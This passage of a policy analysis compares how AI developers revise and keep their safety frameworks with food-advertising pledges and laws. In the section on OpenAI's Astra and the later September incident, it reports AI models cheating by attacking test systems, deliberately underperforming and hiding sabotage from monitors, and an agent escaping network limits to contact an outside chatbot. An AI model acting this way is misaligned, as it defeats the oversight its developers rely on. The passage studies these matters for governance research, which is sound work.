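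- **Internal drafts and minutes.** If the companies had settled their limits before April 2011, the government's draft can't have caused them.
- **Comparisons between countries.** Some countries have had critical research but no bill, and others a bill but little new research. Revisions should follow whichever one matters more.
- **Behaviour after a threat ends.** Companies that fear only regulation should stop tightening their pledge once a bill fails.

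On the third point, the American record offers some evidence that criticism led to revisions, but it covers only a handful of them, all by one programme.

### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic's framework has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Anthropic publishes a list of changes with its reasons for most of them. The table classifies the most important changes. "ASL-3" is AI Safety Level 3, a set of safeguards against misuse of a model and theft of its weights.

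| Date | Change | Direction | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model able to copy itself and adapt would trigger more testing, no longer stronger safeguards | Loosened | This ability, at the original level, did not need ASL-3 |
| October 2024 | The interval for reassessing improved models rose from three to six months | Loosened | Frequent tests left less time for thorough ones |
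| October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Tightened | Progress could outpace the company's ability to assess risks |
| March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Tightened | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 |
| March 2025 | No more duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Loosened | It added unnecessary complexity |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Loosened | They add little to the relevant risks |
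| February 2026 | No more duty to pause regardless of competitors | Loosened | A pause by one company could leave less careful ones in the lead |
| February 2026 | New safety roadmaps and regular risk reports | Tightened | Transparency and accountability |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers | Tightened | None given |
| July 2026 | At least 200 employees see full risk reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Loosened | Some information is too sensitive for a growing company to share widely |
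| July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose when it removes material from a public risk report | Tightened | It already did so |

Most of these reasons are plausible. But the rules Anthropic tightened in 2026 were mainly about what it reports and who reviews it, while the rule it loosened most was about when it has to stop.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to tell a clarification from a loosening. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or if it contributes to a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that the second condition depends on the actual pace, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Suppose that without AI tools, progress would have fallen to 40 percent of its earlier pace, and the tools bring it back to 100 percent. Progress is then 2.5 times as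 fast as it would be without them, but the model has not met the condition because the actual pace has not doubled.

Anthropic argues that steady progress gives little reason to expect a sudden acceleration, which the threshold is meant to detect. That is reasonable, but it also means a developer could rely heavily on AI for its research without reaching this part of the threshold. Anthropic had already revised the threshold in April and says it has been hard to define.

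### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Before 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now commits itself to less than it recommends for the whole industry. For example, it recommends that developers protect any model that could help a well-funded team create a new biological weapon at roughly security level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. For its own models with that ability, it commits only to protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use.

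Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without action from regulators.

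Anthropic removed the commitment because it feared that a careful developer would pause while careless ones raced ahead. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. A supporter could say that it is more honest to withdraw a promise early than to break it later. Critics had relied on the promise because it was supposed to hold even when competition made it hard to keep. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust such promises from AI companies at all.

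The new policy does require Anthropic to explain itself more. The company has to publish a risk report every three to six months and say when it considers a model's risks significant, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. It also promises to try not to weaken the goals in its roadmap "simply because we are unable to achieve them". But it describes these goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

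### Revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, replaced it in April 2025, and explained the main differences in a change log. The company removed the "Low" and "Medium" risk levels because it had not used them in practice, and this change clarified the framework. It made the framework more specific by giving AI self-improvement its own category with two thresholds. It loosened the framework by removing persuasion and by moving nuclear weapons to a list of risks it is still researching.

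One critic quoted by Fortune (2025) accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" but was glad that the company had updated the framework at all.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because, as Axios reported, its models were approaching or reaching critical levels that had been hypothetical when the framework was written. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that applies the framework. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

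Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework. In February 2025 it recommended security levels for each critical capability and addressed models that might deceive their developers. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses. The company said it was responding to new research and experience. It tightened the framework again in April 2026 by introducing "tracked" levels.

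New laws have led companies to write additional documents as well as revise old ones. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework, and Anthropic uses separate documents to handle legal requirements that go beyond its policy. Anyone who looks only at the main frameworks could therefore miss much of the effect of legislation.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

All three companies have written clauses that tie their own precautions to what others do.

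OpenAI's clause allows it to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This last condition sets a low minimum because it depends on the least careful competitor. If that competitor's safeguards stopped half of all attacks, OpenAI could meet the condition by stopping 60 percent, even if it had previously stopped 95 percent. The condition on overall risk might still rule this out, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

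OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 under a framework that included the clause, but it did not rely on the clause in its public explanations of the release.

Anthropic's policy before 2026 had a similar exception in a footnote, which said the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. The Anthropic rewrite of February 2026 replaced it with an appendix that works the other way round. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, only in two situations:

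1. It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
2. It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

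Neither promise applies in a close race if even one competitor is careless. Suppose four competitors are close behind, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of providing strong evidence of its safety. The probability that all four do so is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. The appendix was still in force in July 2026.

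Google DeepMind's clause was the least specific. In its February 2025 framework, the company said only that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

A food company that stops advertising a cereal to children may lose sales to competitors, but the children who see fewer of its advertisements still benefit. With AI, a competitor's model could cause the same catastrophe that a careful developer tried to prevent. The argument for a competitor clause is therefore stronger in AI than in a food pledge, but several developers could each use the others as a reason to relax their commitments.

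### Anthropic activates its ASL-3 safeguards

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, its first use of them. It could not rule out that the model could give someone with a basic technical background significant help in making biological or chemical weapons, though it had not established this.

Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required the company to apply stronger safeguards unless it could make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold. Without such a case, Anthropic applied them. It added classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous content, tightened security, paid outsiders who found ways around the filters, and created exemptions for trusted users.

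The classifiers in these safeguards use computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, which can annoy paying customers, but Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve the safeguards. This is good evidence that a framework can change conduct, because Anthropic had written down both the trigger and the response before the model existed.

However, Anthropic had changed the security standard eight days earlier. ASL-3 already excluded the hardest case, highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version also excluded other sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft. It also said that few employees could steal the model. But one successful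 thief could publish the weights, letting anyone use the model without its classifiers.

The timing has two plausible explanations. Anthropic may have realised that it couldn't meet the earlier wording by the release date. Or it may have looked more closely at which threats mattered because it was preparing to use the standard for the first time. Internal records from early 2025 might show which it was.

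### OpenAI rates Astra Critical

OpenAI had a stricter rule for its highest level. If a model reached Critical cyber capability, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet written that standard, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level.

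On 7 August 2026, one day after concluding that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, OpenAI announced the finding and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. It released the model 27 days later. The table compares the framework with what OpenAI reported doing:

| The framework | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Paused some work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls |
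| Reduce the risk of severe harm during development | Isolated the model, restricted its network access, encrypted saved versions and monitored all its use of tools |
| Update the framework before reaching Critical (an expectation, not a firm promise) | Announced a rewrite on 18 August but released Astra under the existing definition of Critical |
| Publish the test results and describe the safeguards | Published a safety overview and a system card with the release |

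Whether OpenAI followed the rule to halt depends on when the rule took effect. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating only on 1 September, after it had specified its safeguards and judged them sufficient. On that reading, it never had a confirmed Critical model without adequate safeguards, so it never had to halt completely. A stricter reader could say that the evidence was already strong on 7 August, so all development of Astra should have stopped until the new standard was ready. The framework supports OpenAI's reading somewhat better, because it requires additional safeguards and "extreme caution" for a model that is only forecast to reach Critical.

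OpenAI was still in a comfortable position, because it wrote the Critical standard when it already had a model that needed to meet it, and then decided that the model had met it.

The rating still led to stricter controls. OpenAI says that once it saw that Astra might be Critical, it extended monitoring to all use of the model with tools, having previously required this only in training and evaluations. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The company also reserved its strictest security for Astra and other cyber work, and many Astra projects had to wait until they met the requirements.

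The two-week training pause is weaker evidence that the framework changed OpenAI's behaviour. According to OpenAI, the pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, and gave both the break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI would probably have improved its security after the break-in even without a framework. The additional monitoring of Astra is easier to attribute to the rating because it applied to that model and began when the company recognised the risk.

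The safeguards also seem to have improved the released model. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56 percent of cases, and Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own results, and the second test was modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, so it may be a weaker guide to how the models behave in new situations.

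By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could perform badly on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes hid sabotage. OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules in ordinary use. That argument may be right, but it makes the release decision depend more on Astra's good behaviour and less on monitoring.

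OpenAI gave the same Critical rating to GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November. OpenAI's best models can therefore now be rated Critical and still go on sale, provided the company considers their safeguards adequate. This is consistent with the framework, which never banned releasing Critical models outright.

### A security alert in September

A later incident tested one of the new rules OpenAI had announced in August. If a monitor detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff would have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity.

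On 20 September, an agent in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work only after two and a half hours. If the alert was of the most serious kind, staff far exceeded the 30-minute limit.

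OpenAI's response was more cautious than the rule required. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for about eleven days, until 1 October, while it investigated the cause and added two independent barriers. It has also built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The monitor had worked, but staff had been slow to act. The August text alone would not have let a reader predict this exact response, but the incident suggests that OpenAI takes its new controls seriously.

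### An expectation about revisions

Developers will probably tighten their promises when a legislature threatens to regulate them, and loosen particular promises when a threshold is about to restrict an important model. The American food pledge gives some support to the first prediction. The second is based mainly on Anthropic's change to its security standard in May 2025, since no food pledge has ever come close to stopping a company from selling its best product.

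In August 2026, with a Critical model almost ready, OpenAI announced stricter safeguards and did not weaken the published rule, which is evidence against the second half. Its planned rewrite of the framework will be more informative, because the current version also requires OpenAI to halt development if a model can fully automate AI research.

A fair test would cover changes that developers make in 2027 and 2028, including changes to the separate documents they write to comply with laws. Researchers would pair the old and new wording of each change and remove dates, version numbers and the names of companies and models. Raters would see the two wordings in random order, without knowing which came first, and decide which is stricter or whether they are equally strict.

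The researchers would then sort the changes into three groups by date:

- **Legislation.** The change came after one chamber of a legislature had passed a bill on frontier AI safety and before the bill became law or failed.
- **Threshold.** The change came in the six months before a developer announced that a model had reached a threshold, or that it couldn't rule this out, and it affected what that threshold requires.
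- **Ordinary.** All other changes. Any that belong in both of the first two groups should be left out of the comparison.

Each group gets a score:

net score = 100 × (tightened − loosened) ÷ all changes in the group

A group with ten changes, of which five tightened the promises, two loosened them and three did neither, scores 30. The legislation group should score at least 30 points higher than the ordinary group, and the threshold group at least 30 points lower. The first prediction fails if the legislation group scores no higher than the ordinary group, and the second fails if the threshold group scores no lower. Smaller differences in the predicted direction would be inconclusive.

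Each group needs about 50 changes. With that many, the comparison would wrongly refute the expectation about 3 percent of the time, assuming that the true difference is 30 points, the changes are independent and a third of them are neutral. The real margin of error is larger because developers often make several related changes at once.

The legislation window closes when a bill becomes law because a law can have the opposite effect from the threat of one. California's law, in force since January 2026, penalises large developers that don't follow their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It did not give the law as a reason, and the timing may be a coincidence, but researchers should separately report changes made in the year after such a law.

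## What changed when governments set or enforced the rules

After Chile restricted television advertising for unhealthy food, children's exposure to it fell by 73 percent in three years. Children's television audiences were shrinking there, as in the United States, but smaller audiences can't explain why the foods advertised also became much healthier. Other food laws have achieved less. In Australia, auditors counted 619 breaches of mandatory rules in two months.

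Most of the new AI laws work differently from Chile's. Chile's government wrote the nutrition limits itself, while California and New York require developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them. Chile's success is therefore only weak evidence that these laws will make AI safer.

### Chile's two phases

Chile's law applies to foods and drinks that exceed set limits for calories, sugar, sodium or saturated fat. From June 2016, companies could not advertise these products in programmes made for children under 14, or in programmes where children made up at least 20 percent of the audience. They also could not use cartoons, toys or other child-directed content to advertise them in any programme. In June 2018 the government also banned all television advertising for these products between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m.

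Dillman Carpentier, Mediano Stoltze and colleagues (2023), in *Restricting child-directed ads is effective, but adding a time-based ban is better*, examined two sample weeks of television on eight channels from each year between 2016 and 2019. They combined the advertisements with ratings for children aged 4 to 12. These are the daily gross rating points for restricted products, with the middle column estimated from the percentages they report:

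| | 2016, before the law | After the first phase | 2019, after the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programmes | 303 | about 130 | 81 |
| Programmes attracting children | 91 | about 30 | 9 |
| Other programmes | 212 | about 100 | 72 |

Exposure fell 57 percent with the limits on child-directed advertising, and the total fall reached 73 percent once the daytime ban was in force. The first phase therefore accounts for nearly four-fifths of the drop. But the daytime ban came when there was less advertising left to remove, and it still coincided with a fall of more than a third in the remaining exposure. The ban also looks more important when measured by weekly advertisements broadcast for restricted products, which fell from 1,948 in 2016 to 1,237 in 2018, then to 697 in 2019.

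Exposure outside children's programmes, where the American pledge had the least effect, fell by two-thirds. The first phase had already cut it by about half, probably because the ban on child-directed content applied to every programme.

The study has no control group, and Dillman Carpentier and colleagues note that audiences for children's programmes were falling, which could also have reduced children's exposure to food advertisements. The number of these advertisements fell by only 14 percent between 2016 and 2019, but children's exposure to them fell by 44 percent, from 432 points to 242. The average food advertisement therefore reached about a third fewer children.

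Restricted products also fell from 70 to 34 percent of that exposure. If the mix of products had stayed the same, children would have received about 170 points of restricted advertising in 2019:

expected exposure with the 2016 mix = 242 × (303 ÷ 432) ≈ 170

fall due to the healthier mix = 170 − 81 = 89

share of the total fall = 89 ÷ (303 − 81) ≈ 40 percent

By the same calculation, a healthier mix accounts for only about 3 percent of the fall in the American data. In Chile, the law may also have caused part of the remaining 60 percent of the fall, since companies probably dropped some advertisements without replacing them.

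The advertising rules may not have caused all of the improvement in the mix, because the same law introduced warning labels on packages and restricted food sales in schools. Companies may have changed their recipes to avoid the labels. The researchers did not check how many advertised products had new recipes.

Between 10 p.m. and midnight, the law still allowed advertisements for restricted products if they had no child-directed content. Companies did not move their advertising to those hours, and advertisements for restricted products in that period fell by 56 percent.

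In 2019 the channels still broadcast 540 advertisements a week for restricted products during the hours of the ban. Some of these were legal when they aired, because the study applied nutrition limits that took effect in June 2019, a few weeks after the last recordings. Fast food's share of advertising for restricted products had grown from 11 to 30 percent, and many of the fast food advertisements were for delivery services.

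Many young Chileans also still see unhealthy food advertising outside television. Vergeer, Gillis and colleagues (2025), in *The association between exposure to food marketing and dietary intake among youth*, surveyed people aged 10 to 17 in six countries in late 2023. Only 5.5 percent of the Chileans said they had seen no advertising for sugary drinks in the past 30 days, compared with 16.2 percent of the Americans. The survey can't show whether the law reduced exposure, because it has no Chilean results from before the law. It also relies on memory and includes teenagers older than the law protects.

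### Britain's restrictions of 2007

Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, began restricting advertisements for food high in fat, salt or sugar in 2007. By January 2009 it had banned them from children's channels and from programmes "of particular appeal" to children aged 4 to 15. A programme has particular appeal if children's share of the audience is at least 20 percent higher than their share of the population. That is roughly 17 percent of the audience, at most about half the threshold in the American pledge at the time.

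Ofcom found that children saw 37 percent less of this advertising in 2009 than in 2005. According to Just Food, the fall was 52 percent for ages 4 to 9 but only 22 percent for ages 10 to 15. Ofcom had forecast falls of 51 percent for the younger children and 41 percent overall. The rules therefore reduced exposure slightly more than expected for younger children and less than expected for older ones, who watch more programmes made for adults.

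Food advertising outside children's programmes grew from 1.4 million to 3.2 million spots over the same period. Ofcom (2008) had already found in its interim review that food advertising was moving from children's to adult airtime, partly because of the rules.

Adams, Tyrrell and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of Restrictions on Television Food Advertising to Children*, found a less favourable result in the north-east of England. They measured how many minutes of each type of advertising people watched in one week of October 2006 and one week of July 2009. Broadcasters had followed the rules almost perfectly. Of the 68,545 minutes of children's viewing that the researchers could check, only 8 were of advertisements for restricted food, all from a single broadcast. Yet unhealthy food made up 6.1 percent of the advertising children watched before the rules and 7.0 percent afterwards.

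Adams and colleagues report no significant change in this, with an odds ratio of 1.05, but the viewing minutes they publish give about 1.15, which would be a small increase. The total minutes of unhealthy food advertising watched by children in their sample also rose 44 percent. The number of children grew by at most 26 percent in any of the three viewing panels, so the average child probably watched more of this advertising.

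This is hard to reconcile with Ofcom's 37 percent fall. A single week can reflect one large campaign, and advertisers may behave differently in July and October. Adams and colleagues could not identify the exact product in almost half of the food advertisements and had to estimate its nutritional content. Ofcom had data for whole years, but it classified food differently before and after the restrictions and did not use nutritional data for individual products.

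The study's figures for viewers of all ages offer some support for the law. Unhealthy food rose from 5.7 to 8.7 percent of the advertising they saw. If the share had grown at the same rate for children, it would have reached about 9.4 percent, but it reached only 7.0. The restrictions may therefore have protected children from most of a general increase. However, the restrictions probably caused part of that increase by pushing advertisements into adult programmes, which would make this comparison too favourable to the law.

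### South Korea, Quebec and Ireland

South Korea banned advertising for unhealthy food during children's programmes and from 5 to 7 p.m. Dillman Carpentier and colleagues cite a study that found an 82 percent fall in children's exposure during the restricted programmes. That figure mainly measures broadcasters' compliance, because it excludes programmes where the advertising was still legal.

Quebec bans all commercial advertising directed at children under 13, so nobody has to decide which foods are healthy. *Advertising expenditures on child-targeted food and beverage products in two policy environments* found that in 2016 and 2019, companies spent less per child advertising products aimed at children in Quebec than in the rest of Canada, though they still spent a lot. Lower advertising prices in Quebec could explain some of the gap.

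The evidence on digital marketing in Quebec is mixed. *Examining differences in exposure to digital marketing of unhealthy foods* found that Quebec children reported seeing less of it than children in Ontario, which relies on self-regulation. But *Youth exposure to unhealthy digital food marketing* suggests that Quebec's law may be failing online, where much of the marketing appeals to all ages and so doesn't count as directed at children.

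A law can also have the same weaknesses as a pledge. Ireland's broadcasting code applies to programmes where at least half of the audience is under 18 (Khan, Suggs and colleagues, 2024, *Food Advertisement and Marketing Policies Aimed at Reducing Childhood Obesity*). Many food pledges in 2009 used the same 50 percent threshold. *The Impact of Mandatory Food-Marketing Regulations on Purchase and Exposure* reports that after the Irish rules took effect, children's channels showed one food advertisement every two hours, while general channels, which many children also watch, showed one every 10 to 15 minutes.

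### Britain's new rules in 2026

On 5 January 2026, Britain banned television advertising for less healthy food before 9 p.m. and paid online advertising for it at any time. The ban avoids the problem of audience shares, but it has large exceptions. It covers only 13 categories of food, and companies can still advertise a brand without showing a restricted product. It also exempts outdoor advertising, companies' own websites and apps, and small businesses.

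Bone, Beloe and colleagues, in *Mind the gaps*, a report from the research foundation Nesta, estimate that the rules cover 8 percent of spending on food advertising, or about £190 million a year. They expect companies to move most of that money into brand advertising and exempt media, so that the rules would affect only about 1 percent of spending. If the rules also covered outdoor advertising, unhealthy brands and all unhealthy products, they could affect up to 33 percent.

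The 1 percent figure is a forecast that depends on how companies respond. It also measures spending, and an advertisement on a bus shelter may reach fewer children than one that costs the same on television. But companies had good reason to look for alternatives and plenty of time to find them. The government first proposed the ban in 2018, then held eight consultations and delayed it four times. In 2021, after industry objected, it dropped plans to cover companies' own websites and social media. Food companies therefore still influenced the scope of the rules, although they no longer wrote them alone.

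The UK government expects the ban to remove up to 7.2 billion calories a year from children's diets and reduce the number of children with obesity by 20,000. The calorie reduction averages up to about 600 a year for each of the UK's roughly 12 million children, or less than two a day. This average would be misleading if most of the reduction came from the children who see the most advertising.

Early evidence covers what companies did, but nobody has yet published figures on how much advertising children saw. On the rules' first day, Ashley Dalton, the public health minister, wrote of a "positive shift" in advertising since businesses had begun following them voluntarily the previous October (Dalton, 2026). After three months, Ebiquity's *LHF advertising after the watershed* found that companies with well-known brands and a range of products were finding ways to keep reaching audiences, while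 others were reconsidering whether to advertise on television. The Grocer, a trade magazine, defended companies that moved their budgets, arguing that nobody could expect them to stop advertising.

### Mandatory rules that companies broke in Australia

The 619 breaches that Roberts and colleagues found in Australia violated the Children's Television Standards, which legally bind broadcasters. Two campaigns accounted for 577 of them, or 93 percent. Golden Circle, a juice maker that had joined neither of the industry's pledges, ran an advertisement for a competition 108 times during children's viewing periods, and each airing broke four rules. The other campaign, Simplot's for fish fingers, broke the rule on popular characters 139 times.

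Most of the rules Roberts and colleagues checked concerned free gifts, competitions, popular characters and repetition. None set a nutrition limit, so even perfect enforcement would not have kept advertisements for unhealthy food off children's television. A chocolate advertisement could comply with the law, while an advertisement could break it by having a cartoon hero recommend apples.

British broadcasters complied far better with Ofcom's rules. One likely reason is that anyone with audience data could check whether a British programme was covered, while Australia's schedule of children's viewing periods was not published.

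### Three kinds of law

Laws on advertising or AI safety can do three different things:

- A **criteria law** sets the standard. Chile's nutrition limits are an example.
- A **publish-and-follow law** makes a company publish its own standard and penalises the company for breaking it.
- An **audit law** makes a company let someone else check its compliance.

Suppose a cereal maker promises not to advertise to children anything with more than 35 grams of sugar per 100 grams. A publish-and-follow law would penalise it for advertising a cereal with 36 grams to them. The company could avoid the penalty by reducing the cereal's sugar, but also by raising its limit to 40 grams or promising only to "consider sugar content where appropriate". An audit would show whether the company had kept whichever promise it chose. Under a criteria law, neither change to its promise would help the company.

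The laws in Chile, Britain and South Korea set the criteria themselves. Boyland and colleagues' finding that mandatory food rules did better than voluntary ones comes mainly from laws like these, so it can't show what happens when a law only enforces a company's own commitments.

Laws that set criteria also have disadvantages, because a government can set a limit too high or fail to update it. In early 2026, Britain published an update to its nutrient profile model that had been under review since 2018. Bone and colleagues cite estimates that the new version could increase the effect of existing policies by up to 30 percent. An eight-year delay may be tolerable for a sugar limit, but a threshold for AI could be obsolete within months. This is a good argument for letting developers write more of the detail, even though it gives them more control over the standard.

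### Where the AI laws fit

The main AI safety laws mostly leave the standard to the developer:

| Law | In force | Main duties of the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework, follow it, and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework, follow it, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
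| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks, and give the EU's AI Office a framework |

SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must address certain topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security for model weights and the use of models inside the company, but the developer decides where to set each threshold and how strong each safeguard should be. A developer that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This addresses a complaint by Stelling and colleagues, who found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear explanation.

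California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as such a failure. A $1 million penalty is also small for companies of this size, equal to 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer just above the law's $500 million threshold. However, several violations could add up, and a public lawsuit could do more damage than the fine.

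New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The requirement would be a big change for most of these developers. In the twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues rated in 2025, G42 promised annual external audits of its compliance, and Anthropic promised a review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Seven of the twelve got no credit for internal audits, and none promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

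An audit limited to procedure could confirm that a committee met and signed a report without judging whether the committee was right to release the model. A developer with a weak framework could then pass every year, much as food companies pass monitoring under rules that don't cover most of what children watch. These audits would be more useful if auditors also reported which commitments were too vague to check.

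The EU combines binding law with a voluntary code. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce severe risks, protect the models and report serious incidents. It presumes that these duties apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can show compliance by signing the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Meta chose not to sign in 2025, but developers that don't sign still have to comply with the Act in another way.

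The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It partly works like a criteria law, since a developer can't leave out a listed risk. But each developer defines its own risk levels and decides which risks it will accept. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

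### Early signs in OpenAI's legal framework

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework gives an early indication of what these laws change. It covers the same kinds of risk as the EU's Code, including harmful manipulation, which the company's main framework leaves out. It also defines severe harm more broadly than the main framework does, using the same figures as California's definition of catastrophic risk.

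The document is much less definite where the laws leave the details to the developer, as they do with risk levels for manipulation and the coverage of internal models. One document from one company can't establish a pattern, and OpenAI may have planned some of the changes anyway.

Vague wording was common before the laws took effect. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. A law that requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them gives them another reason to keep such phrases, because a promise to consider something is hard to break. Such wording could matter in court. In its dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI defended itself partly by saying that its own wording was ambiguous.

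### Deception and the Federal Trade Commission

A published promise can have legal force even if no AI law requires it. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a developer tells customers that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release, and it doesn't, that statement could be deceptive.

In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The subpoenas do not establish that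 either company deceived anyone.

Deception law covers statements outside a framework, such as those in advertising, system cards and interviews. It also lets investigators compare a public claim with internal documents that outside researchers never see. But the FTC generally has to show that a claim would mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, and many of a framework's technical details may not meet that test. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement of this kind, though it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company breaks it. Deception law also rewards careful wording, as a publish-and-follow law does, because "we aim to test our models" is harder to prove false than "we test every model".

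### An expectation about the wording of frameworks

Laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them will probably improve developers' reporting more than they raise safety standards, and they may make some commitments vaguer. Developers can comply with a reporting duty at modest cost, but a strict and specific commitment to stop development could force them to give up a major product, and they now also risk a penalty if they break it.

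Researchers can test this by comparing the frameworks in force just before each law takes effect with those in force two years later. The dates are the end of 2025 and the end of 2027 for California, and the end of 2026 and the end of 2028 for New York and Illinois. In December 2025, SaferAI published the quotations behind its ratings of twelve frameworks, which are a good starting point for the California comparison.

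They would divide the commitments into reporting commitments, which cover what a developer will tell the public or officials, and conduct commitments, which cover what it will test, protect or stop. Raters who don't know which version came first would then compare the old and new wordings of each commitment and judge which is stricter and which is more specific. A wording is more specific if outsiders could more easily agree on whether the developer had kept the commitment. A commitment that disappears counts as both looser and vaguer.

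Each group gets one net score for strictness and another for specificity. Each score is the number of increases minus the number of decreases, as a percentage of all commitments in the group.

Reporting commitments should score at least 20 points higher than conduct commitments on strictness. This prediction fails if they score no higher. It also fails if conduct commitments score at least 20 on both strictness and specificity, because the laws would then have coincided with real improvements in the standards. A negative specificity score for conduct commitments would support the further prediction that their wording becomes vaguer.

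For example, suppose that of developers' 50 conduct commitments, 20 become stricter and 8 looser, while 12 become more specific and 15 vaguer. The scores would be 24 for strictness and −6 for specificity. The commitments would have become stricter on paper but harder to check, and this result would not refute the expectation.

If a developer copied a standard from a law, such as California's figures for catastrophic risk, researchers should count it separately because a government chose it. They should also repeat the comparison using frameworks written before each law passed, since developers may revise their wording in anticipation. Developers that have frameworks but are too small for the laws to cover could serve as a rough comparison group. If their wording changes in the same way, the laws are probably not the main cause.

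The EU will be harder to include because the public may see only a summary of each framework, although developers must give the full version to the AI Office. A change in the summary could reflect a decision about what to publish more than a change in the framework.

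## How far the food evidence applies to AI

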